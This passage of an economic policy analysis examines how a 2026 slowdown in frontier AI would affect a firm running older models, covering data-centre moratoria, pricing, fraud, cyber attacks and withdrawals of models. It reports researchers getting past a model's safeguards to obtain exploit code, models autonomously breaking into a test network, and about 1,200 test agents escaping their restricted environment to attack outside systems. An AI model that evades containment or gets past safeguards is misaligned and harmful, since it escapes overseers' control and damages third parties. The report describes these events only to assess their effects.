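A limit on data centers would have the opposite effect, because it would restrict the supply of chips for serving models as well as training them. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, applies to sites used for the "development or operation" of AI models at scale, but does not define "at scale". It also covers any site above 20 megawatts, whether or not it runs AI, if the site can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling on its hardware.

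The insurer's server room would almost certainly fall outside the second test, which covers facilities that use as much power as a small town. It would probably fall outside the first too, if it only ran one model for a claims desk. Either test would cover the insurer's cloud provider.

The ban on building and upgrading these sites would also stop construction already under way. The bill also doesn't define "upgrading". Replacing a broken chip with an identical one sounds like a repair, but replacing a three-year-old chip with one that serves several times as many tokens for the same electricity sounds like an upgrade. Prohibiting that kind of replacement would remove one of the main reasons that serving gets cheaper.

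Suppose demand for tokens triples in a year. Smaller models and better software let existing chips serve twice as many tokens, but no new chips arrive. Providers could meet only two-thirds of the demand, and would have to raise prices, limit use or drop the models that use their chips least efficiently. An old model with few customers would be an obvious candidate. A data center moratorium meant to slow the development of new models could therefore shorten the life of the insurer's old one.

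Moving the work abroad would be difficult. The bill would prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment to any country without comparable laws if the hardware is for AI data centers or other large-scale training or deployment. Foreign sites could keep using their existing hardware, and Chinese companies could sell their own chips, but European customers could face a shortage too.

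The moratorium in S. 4214 would last until Congress passed laws on a long list of subjects and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to provide for federal approval of AI products before release, protect against job losses, and give the public a share of AI's profits. They would also have to keep data centers built after the moratorium from raising consumers' electricity bills, and give nearby communities the right to refuse them. Congress could easily take years to agree on all this. The bill will lapse in early January if Congress doesn't pass it first, though its sponsor could introduce it again.

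Laboratories would have some choice about how to divide a fixed number of chips between research and serving customers. Serving customers brings in revenue sooner than training does, so a laboratory might cut research first. The moratorium would then slow frontier development more than if laboratories cut both equally, and the insurer would face a smaller price increase.

### How laboratories might price old models

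Cloud companies already have a way to charge more for old models. AWS's terms for models that joined Bedrock before September 2026 allow a model to enter "public extended access" after at least three months of notice, and its developer may then raise the price. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a page from a personal blog, lists the extended price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Anthropic originally charged $3 and $15.

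At 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per claim, a million claims would cost $22,500 at the original price and $45,000 at the higher one. If the insurer handles that many claims a year, the increase costs it $22,500 a year. Migrating costs $40,000, so the insurer might sensibly pay the higher price for more than a year and a half before switching, if the provider kept the older model available. A laboratory with fewer new models to sell could make good money from customers like this.

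A lab can also raise the price of a current model. Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, then doubled both prices on December 1, as announced. Slower releases would make such increases easier to sustain, because a flagship model normally loses its price premium when a better one comes out.

A firm's bill can also rise while the price per token stays the same. Releasebot reports that Google will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15. The two models have the same rates, but Carbon may write more reasoning tokens before it answers, and Google charges for those as output. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a claim with a 500-token summary costs 3 cents, but would cost 7 cents if the new model added 2,000 tokens of reasoning. A slowdown that reduced forced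 replacements would spare firms some of these increases.

Competition would limit how much a laboratory could charge for routine work. If several cheap models can summarise a car accident well enough, doubling the price of an old one will eventually drive its customers away, though perhaps not until they have time to switch. Only a few flagship models can do the hardest work, and their makers could keep prices high for as long as the slowdown kept rivals from matching those models. Firms that run older models mostly use them for routine work, so they would probably keep paying about the same or less, unless a moratorium made chips scarce or a ban removed their cheapest alternatives.

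## Rivals and attackers who use newer models

The insurer's old model loses some of its value once a competitor can settle claims faster with a better one, even if the old model stays on sale at the same price. The insurer has even less control over its security, because criminals choose which models they use to attack it. A slowdown in frontier AI could therefore affect the insurer even if it keeps handling claims with the same model.

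### When the gap to a rival narrows

The fixed-lag formula also gives the gap between two firms. Suppose a rival adopts each frontier model on release, while the insurer stays 12 months behind. If frontier models improve by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the rival is normally 14 points ahead. During a 6-month halt, the rival gets nothing new but the insurer still receives improvements released a year earlier, so the gap falls to 7 points by month 6. It stays at 7 until month 12, then returns to 14 by month 18. Two years of progress at half speed would narrow the gap to 7 points by month 12 and hold it there until month 24, and it would return to 14 by month 36.

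A temporary slowdown therefore gives the insurer only temporary relief. Once the halt ends, a firm that never upgrades falls behind its rival by another 14 points each year, though the gap stays 7 points smaller than it would have been without the halt.

These figures measure what the models can do, and many firms use far less than that. Mikhailov told PYMNTS that most of the laboratories' enterprise clients "aren't even coming close to using the advanced models' capacity." If the rival bought Claude Opus 5.5 last month and so far uses it only to draft emails, it could spend the halt connecting the model to its claims files, which would put it further ahead of the insurer. A slowdown would not limit an advantage that comes from models already on sale, but the insurer can buy the same models.

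The rival's model also has to do noticeably better work. It probably won't on claims for dented bumpers, but it might on disputed injury claims, where faster and more accurate decisions save legal costs.

### Whether heavy users of AI win business

Suppose handling claims costs 8% of premiums, and the rival's better model cuts that cost by a quarter. The rival saves 2% of premiums, or $20 on a $1,000 policy. Lowering its price by that much could win some customers on a price comparison site, though an insurer can easily lose more than $20 a policy by misjudging which drivers will crash.

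The evidence that AI speeds up tasks is much stronger than the evidence that it helps a firm take business from competitors. The FRED and METR studies measured time saved, not sales, and OpenAI's revenue figures were too old to show a benefit. None of this work compares firms on frontier models with similar firms on older ones.

Growth figures alone wouldn't settle the matter, because many of the heaviest spenders on AI are venture-backed companies that would probably have grown quickly anyway. A more convincing study would follow firms in one trade, some of which got a new model earlier for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a vendor's rollout schedule.

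Without such a study, managers have to rely on judgment. Arun Ramchandran, who runs the engineering company QBurst, told Rediff that enterprises can't currently justify adopting the most powerful models and that most should use cheaper ones. He may well be right about car insurers, because software is a small part of the cost of a policy, but this is less likely to hold for a software company whose rivals can write a product in half the time.

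### Rivals in other countries

Minyang Jiang, chief strategy officer at Credibly, told PYMNTS that pulling back would give an advantage to whoever continues. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, made the same point about countries, telling Rediff that if the United States stops, "then maybe China will go ahead." President Trump called the campaign for government action a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

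Amodei's reply is to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which would protect the American lead, while seeking China's cooperation, because he thinks global pacing is impossible without it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute doubts that these aims are compatible. She told WYSO that Beijing would ask what cooperation means if Washington is also limiting China's computing power. The American lead may also be too short to allow a long slowdown. Anthropic itself says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model intelligence.

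Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei gives too little support for his claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, since manufacturing, energy and engineering talent also matter.

When a foreign AI developer gains ground, an ordinary business does not necessarily lose ground to foreign competitors. If a Chinese laboratory overtook OpenAI, Chinese insurers would not automatically gain American drivers as customers, because they would still need licences, local staff and contracts with garages. If the laboratory published its model's weights, American insurers could use the model too.

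A foreign competitor gains an advantage when it can use a model that domestic firms can't. This could happen if American laboratories held back new models, Chinese laboratories kept improving theirs, and the US government barred American firms from using the Chinese models. The ban that the House committee chairs proposed is too narrow to affect most firms. A general ban during a slowdown would hurt a machinery exporter or a software company much more than a car insurer.

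### How soon fraudsters get new abilities

The insurer's call centre has to deal with whatever software the caller uses. Ben Colman of Reality Defender told PYMNTS that he sees new AI capabilities appear in attacks on bank contact centres roughly three to six months after their release. A year ago, he said, staff examined a suspicious recording or document afterwards, but now attackers use the forgery during a live conversation. He thinks attackers share new tools within weeks, while defenders wait for their procurement departments.

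If Colman's estimate also holds for insurers, new kinds of fraud would stop appearing three to six months into a slowdown. The insurer's own models would keep improving as usual for a year because of its 12-month lag.

Colman sells detection software and gave no figures to support his estimate. The Philadelphia Fed supports his description of live fraud, but not his timing. It reports that criminals increasingly use synthetic voices and video in real time, including in calls to contact centres. Traditional wire fraud typically took two to three days, but fraud using these fakes often takes less than 90 minutes.

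An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that AI-enabled fraud against financial institutions depends on capabilities that are already widespread, not on new frontier models. If that is right, a slowdown might keep fraud from becoming more sophisticated, but the insurer would still get the kinds of fraudulent calls it gets today.

### The AI Security Institute's December results

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how well three OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building the network, with strong defences and no planted way in. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The table's run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve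 hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and its times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Nobody helped the models, and they did original security research, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

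The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. AISI describes its findings as a lower bound, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

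The low cost should worry a mid-sized firm most. Skilled human attackers are scarce, so they have had reason to focus on valuable targets. If a run against a real company cost $168 and one in 50 worked, each success would cost $8,400 on average. An insurer's customer records could easily be worth more than that to a criminal.

A slowdown might have postponed this jump if it had begun after Sol, but it is now too late for that. OpenAI sells the Astra models with safeguards, and attackers will eventually get similar models without the safeguards. Open-weight models trail by several months in cybersecurity, so Haigh expects some to match Astra's abilities during 2027.

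### Attackers with cheap models

Criminals don't need the best model on sale. On November 13, the FBI warned about break-ins that use ARTEX, a free program intended for testing companies' security. ARTEX works with many AI models, and Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers most often paired it with DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. Victims include South Korean financial institutions, which lost the personal information of about 67,000 people. The program's creator withdrew it in October, but copies continue to spread.

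If frontier training halted, these attackers would keep all their tools. The tools could also improve, since a better harness can make an old model more capable for a criminal as well as for an insurer.

Most successful attacks still exploit ordinary neglect. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a summary of the NCSC's annual review, says that none of the AI use the agency saw in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four familiar routes. An FBI official told CyberScoop that the measures that would have stopped past attacks will also stop those of the next 18 months.

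### Whether a delay helps defenders

Delaying frontier AI would hold back a fast-growing hacking threat. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have beaten that trend. At the February rate, the tasks become about 2.4 times as long in six months, an increase defenders would not face during a six-month halt.

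Defenders use frontier models too. Two British pilot schemes used them to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, a British financial regulator, told firms in a joint statement to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can work as fast as AI-driven attacks. The insurer benefits even if it never runs such a model, because its software suppliers can use one to repair the products it buys. A slowdown could delay these tools, and security teams already temporarily lost access to some of them in June 2026.

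The following example compares the two effects. The insurer has a backlog of security repairs that would take 12 months with today's tools, or 8 months with the next frontier model. Attackers get an equivalent model 4 months after the frontier model is released. In one row of the table, there is no slowdown and the release is today. The other three rows involve a 3-month delay.

| Situation | Stronger attacks arrive | Repairs done by then | All repairs done |
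|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Month 4 | 50% | Month 8 |
| All developers delay | Month 7 | 75% | Month 9 |
| Only the defenders' supplier delays | Month 4 | 38% | Month 9 |
| Defenders get the model today, everyone else in month 3 | Month 7 | 88% | Month 8 |

If all developers delay, the insurer is better prepared when the stronger attacks arrive, because it has had 3 extra months to work on repairs. But it finishes the repairs a month later, which gives today's attackers more time. If a month with half the repairs outstanding counts as half a month of exposure, the delay adds about 0.9 months of exposure to today's attacks and removes 0.75 months of exposure to the stronger ones. The delay reduces total damage if the stronger attacks would add more than about 1.2 times the monthly damage that today's attacks do.

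The Astra results make an increase of that size plausible, while the NCSC's review suggests that ordinary attacks still cause most of the harm. However, many of the repairs the NCSC recommends, such as installing updates within hours and removing unneeded internet connections, don't require a frontier model. If the new model wouldn't speed up the repairs at all, a delay by all developers wouldn't hurt the insurer in this example and would give it more time to make them. A general slowdown would probably improve security for a firm that uses that time.

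A slowdown that applies to only some developers is worse than no slowdown if attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere and the insurer can't use it for defence. The insurer does best when a laboratory gives defenders a new model before its general release, although small firms may not get early access. The NCSC has forecast that only some organisations will have AI defences by 2027 and that a large proportion of systems will be more vulnerable. Attackers can then pick the easier targets, so an insurer could face more attacks because its rivals had improved their defences.

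This all assumes the insurer makes repairs during the delay. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames years of neglected maintenance for many of the weaknesses that AI is now exposing, so some firms would probably waste another 3 months. Other firms run systems that nobody can repair. Haigh advises them to replace any that face the internet or take them offline, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken in.

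## What business users experienced when frontier models were held back in 2026

Most of the effects described so far are predictions, but business users have already experienced some small slowdowns. The US government or the laboratories held back frontier models, or the training of new ones, four times between June and December 2026.

| Event | What stopped | How long | What stayed in service |
|---|---|---|---|
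| Withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All use of two released models | June 12 to July 1 | Every other Claude model |
| Limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Access for all but about 20 companies | June 26 to July 9 | OpenAI's earlier models |
| OpenAI's training pause | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Just over two weeks in August | Released models |
| Anthropic's training delay | The start of pre-training for its next model | At least six weeks from November | Released models |

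None of the four took an older model out of service. The June withdrawal is the most informative because it alone took a working product away from paying customers.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a government order to stop foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The suspension appeared on its status page about three and a half hours after the order arrived. Anthropic normally gives customers at least 60 days'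 notice before retiring a model.

Older models kept running, so a firm that used only those, such as an insurer whose claims software ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had nothing to change. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) promised that access to all its other models would continue. GitHub (2026) removed Fable from Copilot, its programming assistant, but kept Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. A notice to Amazon's cloud customers, reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), gave the same assurance as Anthropic's statement.

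The order spared firms that ran only older models partly by luck. The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small model then about eight months old, and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that Fable's abilities were not unusual. But if its results are right, an order covering every model with this ability would have reached many of the cheap and older models that ordinary firms run.

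Some products built on Fable stopped working. Netlify, which hosts websites and applications, reported that requests to the model through its gateway were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know whether the model would return, and that they could use other Anthropic models in the meantime. LLM Gateway, another service, attributed its own suspension of Fable to a usage-policy matter with its supplier and suggested Opus 4.8 or the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet as replacements.

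Opus 4.8, the obvious substitute for Fable, cost half as much but was weaker at difficult programming. Claude Marketplaces, a newsletter for Claude users, cites Anthropic's scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks: 80.3% for Fable and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. A firm that switched back would therefore have seen failures on tasks like these rise from about 20% to 31%. The newsletter also repeats Anthropic's account of how the payments company Stripe used Fable to convert a 50-million-line program in a day. A firm with a similar project planned for late June would probably have postponed it.

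The withdrawal was harder on security teams because no other model on sale matched Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in the month, and that many companies were using it to find weaknesses and test their defences. More than 100 executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that over 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back in the last week of June. Users in other countries waited longer.

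Other customers seem to have lost little. In HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026), the consultant Nick DeCourcy plays down Fable's removal from Microsoft's office assistant and argues that connecting an assistant to a firm's own information does more for adoption than a frontier model does. He advises firms on Copilot, so he has a reason to reassure them. But much of the use that people complained about losing was also at an early stage. The customer service publication CXM (2026) quotes the British MP Alistair Carns, who wrote of companies testing the model and hospitals piloting it.

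Anthropic withdrew Fable after only three days on sale, so few firms could have come to depend on it. Most could go back to whatever they had used the week before and reuse their old instructions. A firm that had spent a year fitting its software to Fable would have faced much more disruption that June.

### Errors and prices on older models

The withdrawal could have hurt firms on older models if Fable's users had crowded onto the same machines. Vercel found that within four days of its release, Fable was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Moving all of that traffic to Opus 4.8 would have raised the older model's load by 22%. But much of it had presumably come from Opus 4.8, so the load may only have returned to roughly its level before June 9. Anthropic could also reuse the chips that had been running Fable.

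IsDown (2026), which collects outage notices from many services, lists Anthropic's incidents from May 18 to June 16. Claude models had 37 incidents of errors or degraded performance in the 25 days before the withdrawal, or about 1.5 a day. They had six in the four days afterwards, also about 1.5 a day.

The list looks less reassuring for Opus 4.8 alone, with six incidents in the two weeks before the withdrawal and five in the four days after. One would expect this higher rate if Fable's users overloaded the substitute, but the evidence is weak because three of the five incidents happened on June 16 and may have had a single cause.

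On June 16, all of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models, including the older ones, had errors for 37 minutes, at a rate that reached about 10%, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). Opus 4.8 kept failing about one request in ten for another 80 minutes. If the insurer's software automatically retried each failed request once, and the failures were independent, only about 1% of claims would have failed twice. On June 22, five models had problems, from Opus 4.8 down to Haiku 4.5, and another incident followed on June 23. Anthropic had not published a cause for that last incident, according to The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026).

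Similar faults were common before Fable existed. The Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data center reliability, put the availability of Anthropic's programming interface at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% for the 90 days to June 10. On August 26, it reported 99.46%, or about 12 hours of disruption, for a period that included the whole withdrawal.

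Older models therefore became somewhat more reliable over the summer as a whole, although a 90-day average can hide two weeks of poor service. If all 12 hours of disruption had fallen within the 19 days of the withdrawal, availability in those days would have been about 97.4%. Actual availability was probably higher, because some of the disruption came in early June, before the withdrawal.

There is no sign that older models became more expensive. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway was flat in June. The average for closed frontier models rose by about 12%, but that can happen just because customers switch to more expensive models. OpenAI's average price rose especially fast, which Vercel attributes to customers sending it less but more demanding work. Anthropic released Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5, in July at the same price.

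Total traffic on the gateway grew by 29% that month, so customers did not stop working while they waited for Fable. Some may have moved to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai that reached the gateway on June 16 at about a fifth of the price of Opus 4.8. Its daily volume had grown about 50-fold by the end of the month. Vercel doesn't connect this growth to the withdrawal, and use of any popular new model grows quickly from a small base.

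### The delay to GPT-5.6

On June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI announced three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, the flagship; Terra, the mid-priced model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. At the government's request, it first offered them only to about 20 government-approved companies. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Everyone else got the models 13 days later, on July 9.

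The restriction covered the cheap models as well as Sol, so it also affected firms that avoid frontier models. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5 and costs half as much, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The claims software usually takes in 5,000 tokens and puts out 500 per claim, so a million claims would cost $20,000 with Terra and $40,000 with GPT-5.5. An insurer that handles a million claims a year and would have switched on the first day lost about $700 to the delay. Hardly any insurer would have switched that fast, so the real loss was probably close to zero. A six-month delay would cost the same insurer $10,000.

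The government's delay of GPT-5.6 Sol may also have affected Anthropic's customers. When Fable returned, Anthropic planned to include it in paid plans only until July 7 because computing power was short. It later extended the date to July 12 and then to July 19. The programmer Willison (2026) attributes the last extension to the release of Sol, which he considers comparable to Fable. If he is right, competition from Sol got Fable's users better terms, and a longer delay would have made them wait longer for those terms.

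Some people had already tested GPT-5.6 and then lost access to it, so for them the delayed release amounted to a withdrawal. Theo Browne, chief executive of the chatbot company T3 Chat, wrote of starting to "go insane without it", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

### Losing a model and waiting for one

For most customers, though, a delay was much less disruptive than a withdrawal. Withdrawing a model immediately breaks the software that depends on it, and somebody has to choose a replacement, check it and explain the change to users. If a new model is delayed, the firm's software keeps working. The firm misses an improvement it never had and may not notice, and it can put off the cost of testing the new model.

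| Firm in June and July 2026 | Withdrawal of Fable and Mythos | Delay to GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a fixed older model | Nothing to change, some brief errors | Nothing to change |
| Buys recent cheap models | Nothing to change, some brief errors | Waits 13 days for Terra and Luna |
| Has put Fable into a product | Requests fail until it switches | Cannot use Sol as the replacement |
| Uses Mythos to find security flaws | Loses its best tool for two weeks or more | Cannot use Sol as the replacement |

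The table doesn't show how much each firm lost because the reporting quotes executives and experts but doesn't measure lost work or sales. Most of the people who spoke up had lost something, while firms that noticed no change had no reason to write to the Commerce Secretary. The public record therefore probably makes the withdrawal look more disruptive than it was for business as a whole.

Firms that had adopted Fable had to adapt again when it came back. Anthropic had added a stricter filter that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during routine programming. In its own products, Anthropic passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a firm paying for Fable could still get some of its answers from an older model. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* advised customers to list fallback models, which the software would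 try in order if Anthropic refused a request. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that the model's performance had worsened.

The episode gave customers a reason to choose models they could replace easily. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out how far they had built AI models into their systems and what they needed to do to keep operating. A firm that already used an older model in production might therefore keep it as a backup after moving to a newer one.

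### The interruptions to training

OpenAI's August pause was closer to what people usually mean by a slowdown, because it stopped training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, stopped work on Astra and slowed other development. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 test agents had escaped their restricted environment in July, and hundreds of them attacked systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 5% of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but Sol's customers could still use it.

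Businesses had little reason to miss Astra during those weeks. Anthropic did not pause, arguing that its own safeguards were good enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Its Opus 5 came close to Fable at half the price (Fortune, 2026). When Astra came out, OpenAI at first gave it only to a limited group of users, according to The Indian Express, so most businesses waited somewhat longer than the pause itself.

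Anthropic's delay to its next pre-training run can't have affected any customer yet. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the next model's security and alignment, according to Common Dreams. If training starts in January 2027 and takes three months, and the model goes on sale after about as long a wait as Mythos had, customers would get it in late July or August 2027, about six weeks later than without the delay. An insurer using models 12 months behind the frontier would be affected in the summer of 2028.

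Even then, a six-week delay would be hard to detect. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, less than the uncertainty in a typical score. The frontier as a whole may not fall behind at all if OpenAI or Google releases a comparable model in the meantime.

The 2026 interruptions were therefore much too short to test how a slowdown affects older models through later improvements. They also left customers with close substitutes. The closest thing to a hold on both leading laboratories lasted five days, from June 26 to July 1, when Fable was offline and only about 20 companies had GPT-5.6. Even then, anyone could buy Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic released a mid-tier model, Sonnet 5, that week, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Chinese developers continued as usual, and no rule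 stopped anyone from fine-tuning a model or building a data center.

Providers continued to retire older models despite the interruptions. At the end of July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop six models from Copilot on September 1, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. An insurer that bought Sonnet 4.5 directly from Anthropic could have ignored all four events, but it still had to find a replacement before the model's shutdown on November 30.
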